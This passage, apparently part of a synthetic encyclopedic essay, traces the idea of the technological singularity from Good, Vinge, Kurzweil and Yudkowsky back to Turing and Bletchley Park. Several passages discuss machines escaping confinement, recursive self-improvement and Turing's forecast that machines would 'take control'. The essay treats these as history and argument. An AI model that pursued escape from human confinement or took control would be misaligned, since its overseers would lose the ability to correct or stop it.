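# The technological singularity: its origins among Bletchley Park's codebreakers, the argument for it, and the "Rapture of the Nerds"

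## What people mean by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through machine intelligence, changes human life so fast or so deeply that earlier expectations no longer hold. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and before long the machines are far beyond human understanding.

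The British statistician I. J. Good, who made the central argument for the singularity, spent part of the Second World War breaking German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The singularity's nickname, "the Rapture of the Nerds", became famous through a science-fiction joke. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who calls the event "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Christ will take the faithful up bodily at the end of the age.

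Bletchley Park was the country house north-west of London where Britain's codebreakers worked during the Second World War. They read German military messages enciphered on the Enigma and Lorenz machines, and engineers built equipment to help them, including Colossus, one of the first electronic computers.

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. The most useful classification comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who believes in one version. Yudkowsky (2007) identified three schools of thought, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" one.

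### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

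Later writers say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". The word covers two kinds of mind that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge distinguished in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Good's definition covers any machine that far outdoes us, whether it is faster or better in kind.

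The mechanism behind the intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which helps to build a still better one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the term more strictly in the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), following a distinction made by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Their example is a program that searches for better neural-network designs. In the strong form, the system gets better at improving itself. They treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state.

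A loop of this kind can exist without an explosion. Yudkowsky's core claim is only that minds smarter than ours would use their intelligence to make smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. His strong claim is that the loop then behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a hundred improvements would lead to ninety more, then eighty-one, then about seventy-three, and the process would die out after about nine hundred further improvements. That would still be recursive self-improvement, and it might change the world a great deal, but the growth would end by itself. At an average of 1.1, it would continue until something outside the loop, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

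Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since its slow step is training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. Because there are several loops, an intelligence explosion might be possible even if software improvements alone couldn't sustain one.

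### The prediction horizon

Vinge's claim is about what people can know. In a 1983 magazine piece, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He had met the problem as a novelist. He complained that to write about a world more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for that world to be intelligible.

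Yudkowsky calls this school the "Event Horizon". Its core claim is that a future with minds smarter than human ones will differ in kind from ours, and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, which it supports with an analogy to chess. You could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only if you played as well as it did, and likewise you could predict what a superhuman mind would do only if you were at least as intelligent.

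A spectator who cannot foresee one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with great confidence, that it will beat an ordinary club player. So the chess example does not show that the results of a stronger mind's actions are unpredictable. People can know a good deal about the result without knowing how the mind will achieve it, at least where they know its goal. Vinge himself made claims about what could follow the singularity. In his 1993 essay, he argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind in confinement, and he named human extinction as one possible outcome.

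The prediction-horizon claim does not need an explosion. One superhuman mind that never improved itself would be enough to defeat human forecasting. It may not even need a superhuman mind. The earliest known use of the word in this connection is in an obituary, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, where the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought this close to his own idea but not the same. Von Neumann, as he read the passage, still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the superhuman intellect was the whole point. (Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, which is right only for Vinge's sense of it.)

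### Accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the third claim famous. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The main idea behind it is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time and so doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than one per cent of the water, judges it safe to go away for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead, because seven doublings multiply the pads 128 times.

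The core claim, as Yudkowsky puts it, is that people expect about as much change in future as they have seen in their own lives, but that they are mistaken because new technology speeds up further progress. The strong claim adds that the curves of progress are smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil makes both claims. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and infers that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting the first decade at twice that pace, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth at 1,024 times gives 20,460 years.

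Kurzweil argues by analogy with gases that a trend can be predictable even when single inventions are not. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. The analogy is weaker than it looks. A gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, and physicists can explain why their irregularities cancel out. There are far fewer technologies, and they share funders, materials and bottlenecks, so their setbacks need not cancel out.

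### Accepting one claim and rejecting another

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims conflict. For example, suppose someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This contradicts both the strong prediction-horizon claim, that nobody can predict what comes after that arrival, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, that progress would stop following the old curve once machines, thinking at electronic speed, did the research.

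Kurzweil accepts the strong form of the accelerating-change claim but rejects the strong conclusion that Vinge's school draws from the event horizon. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, he sets the singularity at 2045, a date that makes sense only if that claim holds. He also uses the event horizon to explain the word "singularity", but he argues that people can reach meaningful conclusions about life after the singularity, just as physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without going inside one.

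Vinge's position is almost the reverse, though less consistent. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) told programmers not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", but also called the singularity the most likely non-disastrous future. He still relied on trends himself. His scenario requires hardware to keep improving at least until people have built their successors, and his 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 rested largely on the hardware curve.

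The same talk contains a good reason to keep the claims separate. Vinge imagines that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software. Kurzweil's curves would keep rising for a time, but no machine would come close to designing its successor. Evidence that computing keeps getting cheaper is therefore not yet evidence for Good's argument.

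Yudkowsky also lists a mocking "fourth meaning", in which the singularity is some unspecified huge event that crazy nerds believe in as a religion. He complains that people who use the word this way haven't engaged with any of the three claims. He criticizes friendlier definitions almost as harshly when they come without an argument. For example, an old FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition.

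### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The standard example is one divided by x, which is ten when x is a tenth and a thousand when x is a thousandth. The result grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it is undefined.

Exponential growth does not reach infinity on any date. A quantity that doubles every two years is enormous after a century, but still finite. Kurzweil concedes that the growth rates he predicts stay finite and only seem infinite to people who have not enhanced their minds. He also writes of a "knee" where the curve turns explosive, but an exponential curve has the same shape throughout, and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the axes. The mathematical image of a singularity therefore does not fit the accelerating-change claim.

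Hyperbolic growth does fit the image, because its doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as capable as the one before. If every generation takes two years to produce the next, growth is exponential. But if better machines also work faster, so that the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the waiting times add up to four years, and the formula fits an endless series of generations into them. Capability has doubled once when two years remain, twice when one year remains, and three times when six months remain. It doubles each time the remaining period halves, so it follows the curve of one divided by x, where x is the time left.

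This is the version of the intelligence explosion that fits the mathematical meaning of "singularity". No real machine would reach infinity, so the formula would stop being accurate some time before it gave an infinite value. Good's argument does not need infinite intelligence, since an explosion that ended at some large finite level would still produce machines far more intelligent than humans.

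Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. A sharp corner in a curve is a singularity in this sense. If progress doubled every two years while humans did the research and every two months once machines took over, the curve would have such a corner. Every value on it would be finite, but a forecaster who extended the earlier part would badly underestimate later progress.

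The comparison with a black hole suits the prediction-horizon claim, though writers mix up two parts of a black hole. The singularity, which Vinge invoked in 1983, is at the centre, where, according to the equations, the mass shrinks to a vanishing volume and the density grows without limit. The event horizon is the surface around it from which no light escapes, and nothing there need be infinite. The horizon is the better comparison for Vinge's point that no information reaches us from the far side, but it is too strict. Nothing gets out of a black hole, whereas by 2005 Vinge was saying only that what comes after the singularity is "less knowable" than what came before. The horizon Vinge describes would also retreat if people became more intelligent along with their machines, while the position of a black hole's horizon doesn't depend on the observer's intelligence.

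Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, argued in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (Templeton, 2004) that the word is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He gave the origin of language as an example of the kind of change the word is meant to describe, because no creature without speech could have grasped what poetry would be. But he noted that language developed continuously, so nobody could point to the second when it began. A reader, Brian Atkins, replied that this objection assumes a slow transition. If a self-improving machine transformed the world in 75.8 hours, he argued, people could look back and name the dates, and the word would be very close to its mathematical meaning.

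## Talk of thinking machines at Bletchley Park, 1941 to 1945

When Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, he had been discussing thinking machines for more than twenty years. He came to Bletchley Park in 1941 as a young Cambridge mathematician and became Turing's statistical assistant in Hut 8, the section that worked to break the German navy's Enigma messages. Logicians already knew Turing for a 1936 paper that described a universal machine, which could carry out any calculation given the right instructions. Donald Michie, who turned eighteen in November 1941, arrived later and worked on the Lorenz cipher, which the codebreakers called Tunny.

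According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, codebreaking took up almost all of Turing's time from 1939 to 1945. He, Good and Michie discussed machine intelligence in their spare time.

### Chess, learning and a lost typescript

According to Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, the first conversations about chess-playing machines were between Turing and Good in 1941. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Hodges on how the talks developed after Michie joined them. The three men discussed how to mechanise thought processes in general, and brought in probability theory and the weighing of evidence. By then, Hodges writes, Turing cared less about machines for particular complicated tasks than about a machine that could learn.

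Chess was an obvious place to start because people regard playing it well as a sign of intelligence, yet its rules are exact and nobody can dispute who has won. Bletchley also had strong players, including Hugh Alexander, the British champion of 1938, who later ran Hut 8.

Michie remembered Turing experimenting with two rules that chess programmers still use, as Copeland (2004) reports in *The Essential Turing*, an edition of Turing's writings with historical introductions. The first, minimax, judges each move by the opponent's best reply. If taking a knight allows the opponent to take a queen, the move counts as a loss. John von Neumann had laid the mathematical foundations of this approach in 1928. The second rule, best-first, gives every available move a rough score and examines the consequences of the highest-scoring move first. This saves work but can miss a strong move that initially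 looks weak.

Michie also recalled that Turing often spoke of machines that would solve problems by using rules of thumb to search through possible solutions. This idea is more general than a chess machine, because the solutions could be anything a machine can list and test.

During the war Turing also circulated a typewritten paper on machine intelligence among some of his colleagues. No copy is known to survive. Copeland calls it "undoubtedly the earliest paper in the field of AI" and thinks it probably dealt with mechanical problem-solving and machines that learn from experience. His only cited evidence that the paper existed is interviews with Michie in October 1995 and February 1998, some fifty years later. He guesses at its contents from the topics Turing was discussing at the time. The guess is sensible, but it cannot show what Turing thought about machines that design other machines.

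### Searching with rules of thumb

Turing and his colleagues worked to turn the skilled task of codebreaking into steps that clerks and machines could carry out. An Enigma machine passed each letter through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and through a set of rotating wheels. Three wheels with 26 positions each give 17,576 starting positions. On the naval machine, the operator could choose and order three wheels from a set of eight in 336 ways. The codebreakers therefore faced almost six million combinations of wheel order and starting position before they considered the plugboard.

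In a memorandum of about 1941 to OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking section, Turing worked out how long the American hand method, as he understood it, would take. The method needed a correct guess at a few letters of the German text, which he gave a one in two chance. It also needed the plugboard to leave two particular letters unchanged, which had a 3 in 65 chance. On average, the codebreakers would have to try about 43 guesses. Testing each guess on 336 wheel orders, at five hours per order, would take 72,800 hours in total, or more than eight years of work day and night.

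The bombe, a machine that Turing designed with Gordon Welchman, made such searches practical. Its operators set it up with a "crib", a stretch of German that they expected to find in the message. Muggleton describes its principle as *reductio ad absurdum*, which means assuming something and seeing whether a contradiction follows. At each wheel position, the assumption that the plugboard joined two particular letters implied further connections. If these joined one letter to two partners, the assumption was false, and if every assumption failed, the position was wrong. The bombe stopped at the few positions it could not rule out. Someone then set up a replica Enigma, typed in the message and checked whether German came out.

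Rules of thumb cut the search further. Early in 1940, John Herivel realised that a German operator sending his first message of the day might be too lazy to move the wheels far from where they stood after he set up the machine. The codebreakers could therefore start with positions close to the letters he sent. Herivel said that this narrowed 17,576 possibilities to "twenty or thirty". The rule could fail, but it worked often enough to be useful. Turing designed an attachment that applied similar guesses inside the bombe, so that the machine would not stop at positions the guesses ruled out.

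Copeland thinks this experience probably influenced Turing's ideas about intelligence. A bombe searched through wheel settings, and a different machine might search through chess positions in the same way. In 1948 Turing proposed that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, but he could not tell his readers where he had seen a machine search. Copeland's inference fits with what Michie remembered Turing talking about.

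### Adding up evidence

Search by contradiction works when evidence is conclusive. Much of the evidence at Bletchley only made a hypothesis somewhat more or less likely, and experienced people had to judge when they had enough of it. Turing and Good replaced part of that judgement with arithmetic.

They asked how much more probable a piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so Turing used the logarithm of the ratio to base ten as a score. He called its unit the ban, after Banbury, the town where printers made the paper sheets for one of the Enigma procedures. A tenth of a ban is a deciban:

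score in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and twenty multiply them by a hundred. Negative scores count against the hypothesis.

If two naval operators enciphered overlapping stretches of their messages at the same wheel positions, the two texts show the same letter in the same place about once in 17 letters, because German uses some letters much more than others. Otherwise, matches occur by chance about once in 26 letters. A match is therefore 26/17, or about 1.53, times as likely if the positions were the same, so it scores 1.85 decibans. A mismatch scores −0.09.

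In a stretch of 100 letters with ten matches, the matches add 18.5 decibans and the ninety mismatches subtract 8.4, for a score of about 10. If the odds were 1 to 100 at the start (−20 decibans), they are now 1 to 10. A second stretch with the same score would make them even, and a third would make them ten to one in favour.

Adding the scores together is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Letters in real words are not independent, so runs of matching letters needed separate scores. But once a mathematician had prepared the tables, a clerk who knew no German could add up the scores and reach much the same conclusion as an expert. Turing also designed a device he called a "majority vote gadget", which automatically evaluated certain hypotheses about the plugboard from unreliable data. Copeland points out that the task was not very demanding, but that people might well say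 it took intelligence if a person did it.

People still chose the hypotheses, guessed the German text, estimated the probabilities and decided what to try next. The methods mechanised judgement within a problem that people had already set up. Good's later argument requires a machine that can design a better one, and that machine would have to do much of the setting up as well.

### Colossus

The bombe was electromechanical, with rotating drums and relays. Thomas Flowers and his team of Post Office engineers built an electronic machine, Colossus, for the work on Tunny. The first Colossus, with 1,600 valves, went into operation at Bletchley on 8 December 1943, and a version with 2,400 followed in mid-1944. Colossus read the enciphered message from a loop of paper tape, compared it with possible settings of the Lorenz machine and counted how often the patterns agreed.

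Colossus combined search with the weighing of evidence. According to Muggleton, one of the main refinements in its use was to order the search by Bayesian reasoning, so that the more probable settings were tried first. He cites the codebreakers' own report on Tunny, which Good and Michie co-wrote.

But Colossus was not a general-purpose computer. Flowers had designed it for one codebreaking task, and it could do only logical operations and counting. It had no stored program, so the operators had to change its wiring with plugs and switches to give it a new job. It could not have run any of the chess schemes that Turing was discussing, or changed its own instructions, as a computer can when it keeps them in the same memory as its data.

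Flowers had shown that engineers could build a large, reliable electronic computing machine. He later told Copeland that once Turing had seen Colossus, Turing was only waiting for an opportunity to build his universal machine. That opportunity came in October 1945, when Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic stored-program computer.

### The chess machines after the war

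The talk about chess continued after its participants had left Bletchley. In the late summer of 1948, Turing and David Champernowne, a mathematical economist, drew up a set of rules for choosing moves that became known as Turochamp. Champernowne described the scoring in 1980: 10 points for a pawn, 30 for a knight or bishop, 50 for a rook and 100 for a queen, plus one for each extra square a piece could move to and three for castling. The system followed captures until no further capture was immediately possible, so that it would not stop counting halfway through an exchange. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against it and lost.

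Michie and Shaun Wylie, another Bletchley mathematician, had a rival scheme called Machiavelli. In a letter to Good dated 18 September 1948, Turing said he was about to write down his and Champernowne's machine so that it could play the "Shaun-Michie machine". The archive of King's College Cambridge holds a copy of the letter.

According to the King's College, Cambridge, catalogue, Turing was replying to a letter of 25 July in which Good had asked how many neurons there are in the brain. They exchanged several more letters that summer, and in September they discussed chess machines and "thinking in analogies". Turing thought that the brain's limitations forced it to use analogies. The letters show that Good was still thinking about brains and machines together three years after the war. The catalogue summaries do not mention machines that build better machines.

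Both chess schemes were what Turing called paper machines, in which a person follows written rules and makes no decisions of his own. In the 1950 *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, he recommended paper machines as "easy, instructive and entertaining" and suggested trying "paper learning machines" too. Good spoke after him and agreed that a chess program should not judge a position by mobility alone.

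According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, Turing tried to program both Turochamp and Machiavelli for the Ferranti Mark I computer at Manchester but finished neither. Dietrich Prinz, who worked for Ferranti, wrote the first chess program that ran, in November 1951. It solved only problems in which White can force mate in two moves, and it tried every possibility, several thousand on average, without using rules of thumb.

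In 1952 Turing played a whole game against Alick Glennie, a computer scientist at Manchester, using his own rules to choose each move. The journalist Martín Stezano reports that Turing needed half an hour or more to work out each one. The paper machine lost in 29 moves. On its last move it took a pawn with its queen, and Glennie moved a rook that pinned the queen against the king. The rules counted the captured pawn, but the search did not go far enough ahead to include the loss of the queen.

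Turing's essay on chess, published in 1953, came closer to the later argument than anything on record from the war. He compared the claim that a program could never beat the person who wrote it to the claim that no snake or other animal could swallow prey heavier than itself. He knew of no reason to believe either, and he thought a machine's speed might let it analyse further ahead than a person could in the same time. He also suggested that a machine could improve its play by varying the values it gave to the pieces and keeping any change that brought better results. This would count as recursive self-improvement only in the weak sense that Zhang and colleagues use, because the machine would get better at chess but not at improving itself.

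Michie made a career of these questions. In 1961 he and a colleague built MENACE, a machine made of 304 matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one layout of the board. The machine chose its moves at random, but after every game its builders made moves that had led to a win more likely and moves that had led to a defeat less likely. Later in the 1960s he founded Europe's first department of artificial intelligence, at Edinburgh, and in the 1980s the Turing Institute in Glasgow. According to Muggleton, Michie chose topics for his *Machine Intelligence* workshops that were close to those he and Good had discussed with Turing during the war, and Good often contributed.

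### How good is the evidence?

Historians have much better evidence of what the codebreakers did than of what they said off duty. Turing's wartime writings on Enigma survive, as does the Tunny report, which the British government released only in 2000. Historians know about the conversations mainly from the participants' memories. The Official Secrets Act prevented the people who had built and used Colossus from talking about their work, and the government kept most of Bletchley's achievements secret until the 1970s. By the time the participants could speak freely, Turing had been dead for about twenty years and artificial intelligence was an established field with its own vocabulary.

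Champernowne's account of Turochamp shows how uncertain such memories can be. He admitted that his memory of which moves the system followed up was "infuriatingly weak", and that he might have been influenced by what he had since read about other people's systems. He recalled that a bishop was worth the same as a knight and that moves were judged by White's net advantage over Black. In Turing's 1953 essay, a bishop is worth half a pawn more than a knight, and Turing prefers to divide White's total by Black's, because subtraction gives the side that is ahead no reason to exchange pieces. Turing may have changed the rules in the five years between Turochamp and the essay, or Champernowne may have misremembered them. Nobody can check memories of the wartime conversations even in this way, because there is no text to compare them with.

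Michie's testimony is the most important and needs the most care. He was there for much of the war, knew Turing well, and had no obvious reason to invent a typescript. But he had founded a department in the field whose birth he was describing, and had done a great deal to promote Turing as its pioneer. He also could not have witnessed the talks of 1941, because he had not yet arrived. Several of the accounts also depend on one another. Copeland relies on Michie for the typescript, the talk of guided search and the wartime chess rules, and Muggleton was once Michie's doctoral student. The *Papers of Max Newman* at St John's College include letters about Colossus that Michie and Good exchanged with the historian Brian Randell, so both witnesses had discussed parts of the story with him, and perhaps with each other.

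Still, the central recollections are believable. Hodges describes Turing and Good discussing chess machines in 1941, Michie remembered similar talk later in the war, and the letters of 1948 show all three men working on the same subject. Turing also wrote about learning machines between 1947 and 1951, and he probably had some ideas about them before 1945.

None of this evidence shows that people at Bletchley discussed an intelligence explosion. The recollections that Hodges and Copeland report are about chess, learning, search and the weighing of evidence. Nobody in them describes a machine that designs a better machine, or a runaway process that leaves people behind. The lost typescript might have contained such an idea, but there is no reason to think it did.

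Bletchley Park therefore has a clear place in I. J. Good's life, but there is little evidence that his later argument for an intelligence explosion began there. He spent part of the war discussing mechanical thought with Turing, and helped to turn expert judgement into sums that a clerk could do. This may well have made it easier for him to believe that machines could one day do any intellectual work, including designing machines, but no source shows him reaching that conclusion before 1945. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which has strengthened the association between the place and fears about superhuman machines. The first firm evidence that Turing had such fears comes from what he wrote and broadcast after the war.

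## Turing and von Neumann on machines that surpass or outbuild their makers

Between 1947 and 1951 Turing lectured, wrote and broadcast about machines that learn and change their own programs, and that might one day overtake people. In the United States, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1948 and 1949 on machines that build other machines. Each man had part of the argument that Good later published. That argument requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and some reason to think that the machines it designs will in turn produce better ones.

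### The 1947 lecture: a machine that alters its own instructions

In February 1947 Turing spoke in London about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. Copeland calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Unlike Colossus, the ACE would be able to change its own instructions while it ran.

Turing's first example was a simple calculation, finding 1/a for a given number a. The machine starts with a rough guess u and repeatedly replaces it with u × (2 − au). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two are 0.24 and 0.2496, which approach the answer, 0.25. To end the loop, Turing had the machine calculate a quantity that is 1 when the guess is close enough and 0 otherwise, and add that quantity to one of its own instructions. When the quantity is 1, the addition produces a different instruction,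 which takes the machine out of the loop.

Later in the lecture, Turing imagined a program that could rewrite itself whenever there was good reason to. After some time, its instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", but the machine might still produce the results its makers wanted, and much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt a lot from his master and added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to call such a machine intelligent.

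Turing also expected machines to take over programming. He divided the people who would work with the ACE into "masters", who planned its instructions, and "servants", who fed it punched cards and repaired it. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would lose their work more gradually, because the computer could be programmed to carry out each technique once it became routine. Turing saw a real danger that they would protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

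Programming is part of making a better machine, so this is part of Good's argument. But Turing had only routine techniques in mind, and he gave no reason why one improvement should lead to a bigger one. Since even a trained mathematician contributes little to human knowledge, he asked, "why should we expect more of a machine?" He did not think it fair to expect a computer to write a great many instructions without human help. The planned ACE would have a memory of about 200,000 binary digits, which he thought comparable to a minnow's.

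### The 1948 report: teaching machines and searching for programs

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing asked how a machine could acquire abilities that nobody had programmed into it. He proposed starting with an "unorganised machine", which behaves more or less at random, and training it with signals that stood for pleasure and pain. In one design, a pleasure signal made the machine's recent tentative choices permanent, while a pain signal cancelled them.

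Working on paper, Turing trained a machine of this type, with some extra memory, to behave as a universal machine. He first observed it for thousands of steps to work out its internal structure, then rewarded or punished each choice until the machine matched the design he had in mind. He found the method "perhaps a little disappointing". Nobody teaches a child this way, and the machine learnt nothing that he had not already worked out.

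The report also contains an idea closer to self-improvement. Every program can be written as a number, so finding a program that does a certain job within a certain time means finding a number with a certain property. Testing the numbers in order is hopeless because the right one would normally lie, by Turing's estimate, between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. He suggested that the machine instead search through proofs in a logical system until it proved a theorem that supplied the answer.

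A machine that can search for programs could, in principle, search for a better program for searching, but Turing did not take that step. He was also wary of talk about machines that modify themselves, which he called "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. In his mathematical sense, a machine is the complete set of rules by which each of its states leads to the next, and those rules never change, even when the machine overwrites the program in its memory. His objection is mainly to the wording and doesn't rule out self-improvement, since a computer with fixed rules can still run better and better programs.

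A more serious difficulty comes from what Turing called the "cultural search". He wrote that a person who grows up in isolation develops no intellectual power. Other people spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of those around them, and may then make a few discoveries of their own. He concluded that the whole human community carries out the search for new techniques. If he was right, a machine that outdoes any single engineer would not match engineers as a community unless it were much faster than a person or there were many such machines.

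### Child machines and critical mass

Turing's best-known paper on the subject, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. Most of it concerns the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Near the end, Turing discussed how to build a machine that could pass the test.

Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a thousand million binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce the whole program, if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested that people could program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind.

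Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learnt, change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it.

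In Turing's account of the child machine, the experimenter is always a person. If a machine took over that role and did it better than a person could, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Turing came close to saying so elsewhere in the paper. He argued that a machine could help write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its structure, and he thought both would be possible in the near future. But he was answering the objection that a machine cannot think about itself, and he drew no conclusion about how quickly machines would improve.

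In the paper, Turing also compared minds to atomic piles, as people then called nuclear reactors. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion of people were "super-critical", and a single idea might lead them to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical. He then asked whether a machine could be made super-critical.

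The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction of improvements. If each idea leads on average to k others, and k is less than 1, a single idea results in a total of 1/(1 − k) ideas, including the first. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Small differences in k therefore change the total greatly when k is close to 1, which may be why the image appealed to Turing. He admitted that it was not a convincing argument and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

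In Turing's version, however, ideas multiply within one mind. A super-critical person who works out a theory still has the same brain afterwards. Turing said such people already exist, and their ideas have not set off runaway growth in their intelligence. To reach Good's conclusion, he would have had to argue that a machine's ideas could improve the machine itself.

### Machines that take control

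Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of about 1951 for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He described a machine that kept an indexed record of its experiences. To make a choice, it would look up similar situations and how its earlier choices had turned out. If the evidence was mixed, it might at first use a crude rule, such as doing whatever had the most past cases in its favour.

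Turing expected that at a very late stage of its education, the machine would probably have investigated for itself which rule to use. This is the closest he came to what Zhang and colleagues call strong recursive self-improvement, because the machine would be improving how it learns. He did not connect this idea with the prediction people now remember the talk for.

Turing made that prediction at the end, where he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. Once they existed, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people would have to expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Turing had also listed in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. In the novel, the people of a remote country have destroyed their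 machines for fear that the machines would replace them.

In the talk, Turing claims that machines will surpass people, that this will happen quickly and that people will lose control, but he gives little support for these claims. A machine that did not die could keep accumulating experience, and it could learn from others through conversation, but neither ability amounts to designing a better machine. Human communities also accumulate knowledge, even though their members die. Machines might accumulate much more, but Turing did not try to show that this growth would be self-reinforcing.

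Later readers can easily miss how little support Turing gave for his prediction. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), a timeline by the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser under his screen name, quotes Turing on the possibility of a rapid takeover but replaces the sentence about death and conversation with an ellipsis, which leaves out his reasons. Copeland dismisses Turing's vision as "comic-strip stuff", but also thinks it shows how well Turing understood the potential of a universal machine when the only computers were tiny.

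Turing was more cautious about dates in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines ever thought more intelligently than people, it would almost certainly happen within the next millennium. People would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, which no longer worried people because they had lived with both animals for so long.

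In the same broadcast, he explained that imitating more complicated brains would not require more complicated computers, because a universal machine needs only more memory and a different program. He thought that imitating a human brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, but that all the extra complexity would be in the program. He compared writing such a program to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to write.

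### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Von Neumann also began with Turing's universal machine, but he asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over the course of evolution some of their descendants have become far more complex. Ordinary experience suggests that machines cannot do the same, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. To build a second machine, the first must contain a full description of it and equipment for following the description, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last.

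In a lecture of September 1948, von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, showed how a machine could escape this decline. He imagined it floating in a reservoir with a plentiful supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. It would have three components:

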